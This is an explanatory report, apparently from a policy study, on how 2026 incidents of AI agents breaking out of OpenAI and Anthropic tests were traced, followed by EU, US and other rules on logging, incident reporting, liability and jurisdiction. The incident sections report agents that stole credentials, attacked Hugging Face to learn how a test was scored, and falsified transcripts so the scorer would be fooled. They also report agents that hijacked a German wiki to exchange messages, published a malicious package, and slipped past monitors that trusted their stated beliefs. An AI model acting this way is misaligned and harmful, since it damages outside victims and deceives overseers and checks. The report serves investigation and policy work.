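1. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run.
2. The investigation led to an account on an outside storage platform, which the agents had used to hold files for their attacks.
3. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
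4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.
5. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its investigation, along with the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence because more than one intruder can steal the same credential. OpenAI concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account and the server name made coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

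On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account of other organisations' involvement (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests. The agents had used an outside system that an unknown third party had set up and labelled CyberGym, the name of a related test. An investigator who relied on that label could have blamed the wrong people.

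### What the transcripts revealed

OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

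This access changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. The transcripts suggested instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many already had an answer but expected the scorer to reject it. Hugging Face could establish from its own records what the agents had taken, but OpenAI held the evidence of why they took it.

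Telling the agents apart was difficult even with full transcripts. Many at first shared one Artifactory credential and later posted messages without logging in. On the board, they used names they had chosen. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An instance identifier that the agents couldn't choose or change would have prevented this confusion.

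Some of the transcripts were also partly false. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, because they believed the scorer would read the transcript. The researchers found small-scale substitutions of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and a hash chain would not have revealed them.

OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. It supplied the transcripts, and provided a more complete set after the researchers pointed out gaps. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing, and there was so much text that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They say that, apart from the removals noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did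 not check why OpenAI had missed the early signs, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months, though METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could make the basic facts public sooner.

### Traces on public websites

Outsiders found other incidents without access to OpenAI's records. In May and June, a group of agents took over parts of a German wiki to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. It accepted that it needed to be more open about such incidents but said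 the industry had no clear standard for reporting them, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

The wiki let investigators compare other suspicious activity with that of a group of agents whose operator had admitted responsibility. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the research organisation Transluce in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Urlquery opens links that people submit, checks them for security problems and publishes a report on each. The agents had used it in place of a browser, so their requests were public.

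Cable and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents and graded them by confidence. The scans date from November 2025 to September 2026. The evidence from 6 March 2026 is stronger than the evidence from November 2025. On 6 March, a visitor looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another and finally packed a small program into a web address. In November, the visitors made simpler requests for theme-park and Thai government statistics.

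Recognising an agent did not identify its operator, so Cable and colleagues compared the scans with the wiki. Many of the requests concerned the same data sources as the wiki messages, used similar methods and fell in the same weeks, and activity on the wiki and the scanning site collapsed on the same day. On this basis they attributed attempts to break into Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the agents behind the wiki messages. They did not directly link a third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, to those agents.

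The Transluce report appeared on the day of Albanese's announcement, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in the Australian incidents. This supports the method, at least for the Australian institute. But the public scans date the attempts on the institute to 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare portal was accessed, while the tabled documents describe an attempt before that. The outside researchers therefore probably found related activity, not the complete Medicare incident. They found no sign that any of the three attempted break-ins succeeded, but they couldn't see private scans.

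A week later, Transluce published evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. On 17 June, agents had used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one rudimentary hacking attempt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the agents' task from the codes in the requests. The codes stood for the 2017–18 school year, pupils who reported race-related bullying, and four southern states, which matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a test of web research published by Google.

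More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of these used the same codes. Both clues are consistent with an OpenAI test but don't prove it, because any developer can use a public set of questions, and senders can write whatever they like in a tag, as they can in a user-agent string.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Canada. On two days in May and June, the archive had recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, including 13 apparent hacking attempts. The methods resembled those of agents that Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

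The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours studying the public evidence. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that the agents had examined a wider range of sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. The agents had also obtained data from test versions of some sites, though as far as the investigators knew, all of it was already public.

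This was a useful check on what the agents did but a weaker one on who ran them, because Majid and colleagues started from activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI and relied on some of the same archives. Some of the agents' methods had also erased records or put them out of reach, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

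OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

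In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the testing partner's environment actually had it. One victim had no connection to the test. Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The registry's defences removed the package, but nobody learned from the removal that an Anthropic test had produced it.

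Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR's planned investigation.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages.

1. A first scan looked through about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
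2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Because the second search found the known cases again, its negative result is more convincing than the first one's. The first scan may still have missed some runs with internet access, or Claude may have misjudged a transcript, and Anthropic's conclusion does not rule out less serious incidents.

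Anthropic also had to revise its July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September it regretted basing such strong claims on what Claude had said it believed. When researchers restarted the run in which the model had published the package and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

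Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic published the transcript of the package incident, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* noted that its July report did not name the three organisations. The countries where the effects fell are therefore unknown. METR's investigation had only been agreed when Anthropic published its September account.

### The cases compared

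Some of the delays below are measured up to when the victim received a notice, and others up to when the victim learned the operator's name.

| Case | How it came to light | Link to the developer | Delay | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI searched old runs | OpenAI's own records | 83 days from access to the email | US developer, Australian agency |
| Hugging Face | The victim's monitoring | Matching credentials, storage account and server name | 9 days from the first break-in to the operator's name | US developer; victim's servers in four cloud regions |
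| German wiki | A Reuters report | OpenAI's confirmation | About 11 weeks from the last activity to Fortune's report of the confirmation | US developer, German site |
| US Department of Education | Transluce searched a public archive | "oai" tags and a test question | 100 days from the requests to Transluce's notice | US site, evidence in Portugal |
| Library and Archives Canada | Transluce searched the same archive | Similar methods only | No confident attribution | Canadian site, evidence in Portugal |
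| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic searched old runs | Anthropic's own records | Three to four months from the earliest incident to the notices | US developer, victims' countries undisclosed |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic corrected its first search | Anthropic's own records | About seven months to discovery | US developer, victim's country undisclosed |

Hugging Face had the shortest delay and was the only victim in the table to notice the agents itself. Its logs and OpenAI's shared several distinctive details, so the two companies needed only one exchange to connect the logs. In the Medicare case and Anthropic's incidents, the developer had to find the harm and then tell the victim.

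Borders caused less of the delay than might be expected. OpenAI's email reached Australia at once, and the delays came before OpenAI sent it and after it arrived. The researchers could read a Portuguese archive without legal process because it was public. Borders would have caused more delay if the evidence had been in private logs abroad and the developer had refused to cooperate.

### What would have shortened the delays

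Monitoring runs live could have saved the most time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. With a similar system for the Medicare agent's run, OpenAI might have learned of the access in minutes instead of up to 54 days.

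Monitors have to check more than the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the package incident, because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A gateway that records every outside address would have shown a connection to a real package registry, whatever the model wrote. When agents go through a service such as urlquery, however, the gateway records the service's address instead of the final destination, so investigators would also have to search the content of the requests.

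OpenAI already knew which agent had acted and which portal it had reached, so no tracing tool would have shortened the 29 days between its internal record and its email to Services Australia. A legal or contractual deadline for telling victims would have helped. The next nine days were lost in Australia. A staffed contact point for reports from AI developers, with a rule about whom to alert, could have replaced the daily check of a public inbox.

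In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials worked as accidental canaries, since they appeared both in the victim's records and in files that OpenAI's agents had left. Hugging Face could have sent hashes of the credentials it had cancelled to the main model developers on 16 July and asked them to search for matches. This might have identified OpenAI up to four days earlier. But the developers would have had to search their own test runs too, because a search of customers' sessions alone would have found nothing.

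Stopping the ExploitGym run after the alert of 27 June might have saved time and also prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began two weeks later and grew out of further runs of the same test. OpenAI had enough information to know that agents were misusing its server, but not enough to predict where they would go next.

Signed requests would have helped most with the public traces. If the requests to the Department of Education had carried a valid signature from an OpenAI address, nobody would have had to interpret an "oai" tag. But an agent evading its restrictions can't be relied on to sign, so the developer would have to add the signature at a gateway the agent doesn't control, and OpenAI's agents took control of the server that relayed their traffic. An archive that relays a request would also have to keep the signature or pass it on. For now, it may be quicker to ask the archive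 which network address made the request, since websites normally receive this address even if they don't publish it.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The disclosed cases are a selected sample. They come from two developers that searched their own records, a technology company with strong monitoring, and agents that happened to use services with public archives. An agent that changed a small company's records without using a service that keeps a public archive would probably not appear in any of these searches.

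The sample also favours incidents with good evidence. Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of its benchmark tests, so it could search months of them. A provider that keeps no prompts for a customer's agent could not do the same. Developers who lack the money for a search on Anthropic's scale are less likely to find their incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive.

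Publicity can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might deter other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A developer that searches and publishes will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, so these cases can't show whose agents cause the most harm. The delays in the table are probably also shorter than those for agent incidents in general, because the table leaves out cases nobody has discovered.

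## Legal duties to keep records, report incidents and answer for agents

Most of the records that make tracing possible exist because a company chose to keep them. Some laws now require AI companies to log what their systems do or to report serious incidents. But as of December 2026, the EU's logging rules have not started to apply, and the AI reporting rules already in force mainly cover developers of the largest models. None of these rules requires the Dublin company to report that the guest lost her room, although the company may still have to compensate her.

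### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who can get a loan. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The Dublin company is both, because it built its booking agent and runs it.

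- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* mostly leaves open what a log should contain. It requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use, but lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. There is no such list for hiring agents, so their logs might omit a field that an investigator later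 needs. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

The ability to act on its own doesn't by itself make a general-purpose agent high-risk. Annex III doesn't mention hotel bookings, so the Dublin company's agent falls outside these duties. If the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply. They would apply even if it had bought the agent from another company, because Article 25 treats whoever repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use as its new provider. The original provider then has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose agents therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

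Article 25 could also help the provider of a high-risk system get records that other companies hold. It requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A hiring company could use this agreement to get response identifiers or find out which region a model ran in. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

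### When the EU duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts using a hiring agent in 2026 might therefore have no duty to log the agent's actions in 2029. Agents often receive new underlying models, and the exemption would end if such a replacement counted as a significant design change.

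The Omnibus also normally gives the EU's AI Office exclusive authority to supervise an agent if the same company or group developed both the agent and its general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The Dublin company uses another company's model, so national authorities would supervise its agent. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

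### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

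A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which helps with agents because working out which step caused the harm may take longer than 15 days. The provider also has to investigate, and it mustn't alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first telling the authorities. For example, if a hiring company replaced its agent's model the day after an incident, nobody could replay the incident under the same conditions.

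The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act started to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the duty probably covers no systems yet. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template, and wants them to align with the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. A shared format would make it easier to match reports from several countries about the same agent.

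Steptoe points out that the EU's duties for general-purpose models are already in force and that the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

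### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if they believe it poses an imminent threat of death or injury. CalMatters (2025) reported that fines can reach $1 million per violation.

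The definition is narrow. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

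A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The deception category covers only behaviour that occurs outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt. The law's deception category comes closest, because the agents had made some transcripts show false commands, but that category also requires increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it was a mistake to leave such an attack out. OpenAI had opposed the law but after the attack asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

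Victims might not learn of an incident even when it must be reported. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public records laws and that the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Regulators can still learn from the reports whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved such use.

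New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Singapore and China

Singapore has no binding duty to log AI agents' actions, but its government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It later hosted the international meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus. In the Consensus's companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

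China's general cyber security law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not an agent produced the traffic. The logs could show which address contacted a server, but not the text that led an agent to do so. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report larger incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved.

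### The duties compared

The table also includes the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it contains a duty to warn the people affected.

| Rule | Applies in December 2026? | Who must log what, and for how long | Who must be told, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not in practice | Providers and deployers: automatic event logs, at least six months | Authorities where the incident occurred: 15 days, 10 for a death, two for the gravest cases |
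| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Developers: records of serious incidents | AI Office: two to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No duty to log agents' actions | State emergency office: 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No duty to log agents' actions | State authorities: 72 hours |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Voluntary | No binding duty | No binding duty |
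| China, cyber security rules | Yes | Network operators: network logs, at least six months | Authorities: one to four hours for larger incidents |
| GDPR, personal data breaches | Yes | The organisation responsible for the data: a record of each breach | Data protection authority: 72 hours; the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

All the reporting periods depend on someone noticing the incident. A company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report, so these rules work best when a separate duty requires it to monitor its agents.

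### Would any of these rules have helped in the Medicare case?

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. None of the rules in the table would have required it to tell the agency sooner.

If the incident had qualified under SB 53, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the incident caused no death or injury, and nothing made public suggests a catastrophic risk. The report would also have gone confidentially to a California office. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on 15 August, but the act was not yet in effect, and that report would have gone to New York.

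Among the duties in force, the EU's five-day limit for reporting serious cyber security breaches is the most likely to have applied. The five days would have ended on 17 August. However, it is unclear whether the duty covers break-ins by a model as well as attacks on the model itself. The duty also concerns models on the EU market, while an agent in a training run may use an unreleased model. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office in Brussels, which would then have had to decide whether to warn Australia.

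Data breach laws come closer to what Australia needed because they can require a warning to the people affected, but they generally put this duty on the organisation that holds the data. Here that was Services Australia, which didn't know about the intrusion. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

A more useful rule would require whoever operates an agent to notify the owner of any system the agent enters without permission. With a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard about the incident by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

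### Long retention and data protection

Investigators want detailed logs kept for a long time. But the Dublin company's logs contain its users' travel plans and may contain other guests' names. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. It sets no fixed period, so the company has to justify the one it chooses.

The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict, because its six-month minimum applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A company could therefore face one regulator who thinks six months is too short and another who thinks it is too long. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a separate Digital Omnibus, but member states disagreed about its content and postponed a vote planned for June, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

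Six months is also a short time to keep records of agent incidents. It would have covered the 83 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have found it.

Companies can reduce the conflict in several ways.

To minimise the personal data it holds, the Dublin company could log that its agent released reservation 9026 without logging the guest's name, which the booking service already has. It could also delete the full text of model calls after 30 days and keep only times, tool calls and identifiers. These steps would protect most users with few drawbacks, but deleting the text would remove the record that would show whether a stranger's hidden instruction had steered the agent.

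The company could encrypt each run's content with a separate key, then destroy that key to erase the run, including any backup copies. Encryption protects the log against thieves, but the content is still personal data as long as someone has the key, so the company would still need a reason to keep the content.

The company could seal its records by splitting each decryption key with an independent body, so that neither could read the content alone. They would open a record only for a stated reason, such as a court order or a complaint from an affected party, and would log each opening. This preserves the evidence and limits casual browsing, but it depends on the independent body being available and resisting improper requests.

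Deletion is a problem for tamper-evident logs because removing an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. The company can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the chain, calculated with a random value as described earlier. When the company deletes the content and the random value, the chain still verifies, and nobody can recover the guest's details by guessing. The log still shows that an entry existed at that time.

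Combining methods seems better than using any single one. For instance, the company's engineers could read full records for 30 days, and then the records would stay sealed until a year had passed. If a guest complained during that year, the company would keep the records of that run until the dispute ended. The one-year limit is a judgement, but it would cover every delay of known length in the 2026 cases.

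Data protection law can also help affected parties. If the guest in São Paulo learned that the Dublin company was involved, she could ask it for the personal data it held about her. Including her reservation number in the request would help, because the company might otherwise reply that it had only a reservation number and could not tell that it was hers.

### AB 316 and the "AI did it" defence

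A log helps an affected party only if the law allows a claim against someone. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, removes one obstacle to such claims. A company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant under AB 316 can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, so the company would not be automatically liable. If the guest sued in California, the Dublin company could not argue that its agent had chosen the release tool on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a booking service to let one customer's agent release another customer's reservation. Both sides would need the trace, the tool list and the records of who approved it.

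Older law can also make companies and users responsible for what their agents do. An employer is often responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their authority, and Baker McKenzie expects courts to ask similar questions about the permissions and credentials a company gave its agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to form a contract without human review, as long as its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether a user has to pay for a room upgrade that her agent accepted could therefore depend on the delegation records discussed earlier.

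These rules work best when one agent acts for one company. Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 and the EU AI Act assume a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, which is a poor fit for systems with several agents. If agents from six companies together book every room in a hotel, AB 316 stops each company from blaming its agent but doesn't help a court divide responsibility among the companies. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before such cases force courts to improvise.

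### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, which prohibit unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state can make this argument by showing what OpenAI knew and did, without having to show what the agents intended.

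The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even a public authority in OpenAI's home state has struggled to get the evidence, and a private claimant would probably find it harder.

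The date when OpenAI discovered its loss of control is disputed, and it would matter under any reporting law. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the loss only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's timeline, its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Its responders had also traced an alert to the same test in June. A court applying a 15-day deadline would have to decide which of these events counted as discovery.

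### Does existing law suffice?

Lawyers disagree about how much new law agents require. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, argues that consumer protection and product liability law can already meet much of the need. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Its main advantage is that a court can apply it to a new kind of agent without waiting for a legislature.

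Ryan Calo, a law professor also quoted by Axios, is more cautious. He thinks that if judges see AI as socially useful, at least, they are unlikely to impose strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. This is difficult while the industry has no settled safety practices to compare the company with. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger controls, as it did in computer security.

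Two articles in Just Security, a law and policy journal, find larger gaps in the law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

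The hotel-booking example suggests why model developers are harder to hold responsible than the companies that use their models. The Dublin company chose the tools, held the key and profited from the booking, so a court has several ordinary grounds for holding it responsible. The model's developer supplied the output that selected the release tool, but it can reply that it had no control over the tool list and never dealt with the guest. To show that the developer was careless, the guest would need evidence of how it tested the model, which only the developer has. A developer is easier to hold responsible when it runs its own agents, as OpenAI did, because it can't blame a customer.

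Better access to evidence might therefore help claimants as much as a stricter standard of liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not compensate a guest who just lost her room. She would have to rely on contract or negligence law, and bringing the claim could easily cost more than the room.

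## Jurisdiction and access to evidence in another country

If the guest in São Paulo wants compensation from the Dublin company, she needs a court that will hear her claim and a way to get evidence from abroad. Both depend on jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make rules for an act, judge it, or enforce a decision about it. States can often apply their laws to an agent's action in another country, but they can rarely collect evidence there without that country's help.

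### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Brazil's parliament could pass a law covering foreign companies whose agents cancel bookings made in Brazil. A court in São Paulo could then hear a guest's claim against a company in Dublin. But Brazilian officials could not copy the company's server in Dublin or take money from its Irish bank account unless Ireland consented, because a state's power to enforce its laws normally stops at its border.

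The classic authority on jurisdiction across borders is the 1927 *Lotus* case. A French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer when he reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. But it let Turkey try the officer in Turkish courts for an act outside Turkey, partly because the effects occurred on a Turkish ship.

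If the guest won in São Paulo and the company refused to pay, she would have to ask an Irish court to enforce the judgment. The court would probably refuse if the company had no presence in Brazil and had not taken part in the case. She might do better to sue in Ireland from the start, since a company can always be sued where it is based.

States have more influence over companies that do business in their territory. In 2023, Brazil's Supreme Court confirmed that Brazilian authorities could order foreign internet companies serving Brazil to hand over data directly. A large model provider with Brazilian customers has much more to lose by disobeying such an order than a Dublin travel company with no business in Brazil.

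### Which states can claim the lost room

States usually justify applying their law by pointing to where someone acted, where the effect occurred, who acted, or who suffered the harm. All four grounds apply to the hotel-booking example, assuming the user is Canadian and the guest is Brazilian.

| Ground | Relevant facts | States with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where the act took place | The runtime was in Dublin, the model ran in Frankfurt, and the booking server was in Singapore | Ireland, Germany, Singapore |
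| Where the effect occurred | The record changed in Singapore, and the guest lost her room while in São Paulo | Singapore, Brazil |
| Who acted | An Irish company ran the agent for a Canadian user, on a US company's model | Ireland, Canada, United States |
| Whom the act targeted | A Brazilian guest lost the room, though nobody chose her because she was Brazilian | Brazil |

Six states therefore have some claim to jurisdiction over one cancelled reservation. Ireland's is probably the strongest, because the company that chose the tools and ran the agent is there. Germany's is weak, because the model provider's software picked Frankfurt for spare capacity and could have picked another city a minute later. Canada's is weak too, because the user asked only to move her own booking.

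International law has no general rule for choosing among these states. Courts sometimes decline a case that has a closer connection to another country, and governments can agree on who should prosecute. Otherwise, a company may have to obey several laws at once. In a small case such as this one, the more likely problem is that no authority acts, because each can reasonably expect another to deal with it.

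### How far particular laws reach

The EU AI Act and the GDPR both apply to some companies outside the EU, but on different grounds.

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers based in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if the system's output "is used in the Union". Suppose a company in Toronto uses an agent there to rank applicants for a job in Berlin, and the Berlin office hires from the list. The Act covers the Toronto company, even if the agent and the model both ran in Canada. An introductory note to the Act refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, a narrower test that could matter when an agent sends output to the EU without anyone having planned it.

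Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were doing training or test tasks. It is unclear whether the exemption covers an agent that leaves its test and edits a German wiki, because the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose.

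Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any processing of personal data connected with an establishment in the EU. The Dublin company therefore owes duties to the guest in São Paulo, although she is neither an EU citizen nor in the EU. A Toronto company with no EU office would be covered only if it offered goods or services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour there. A guest in Berlin who lost her room to that company's agent might have no claim under the GDPR, because the company had never dealt with her.

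Where the model ran is not decisive under either article. If the company, its market and the use of the output are clear, an investigator can often apply both laws without technical evidence of where a model call ran.

Computer-crime laws can apply across borders. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communications. Australia's Criminal Code covers computer offences whose results occur in Australia, even if all the conduct took place abroad and the offender is foreign. If an agent run from the United States breaks into a server in Canberra, both countries' laws could therefore apply, provided that somebody had the required state of mind.

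### Intrusions that nobody intended

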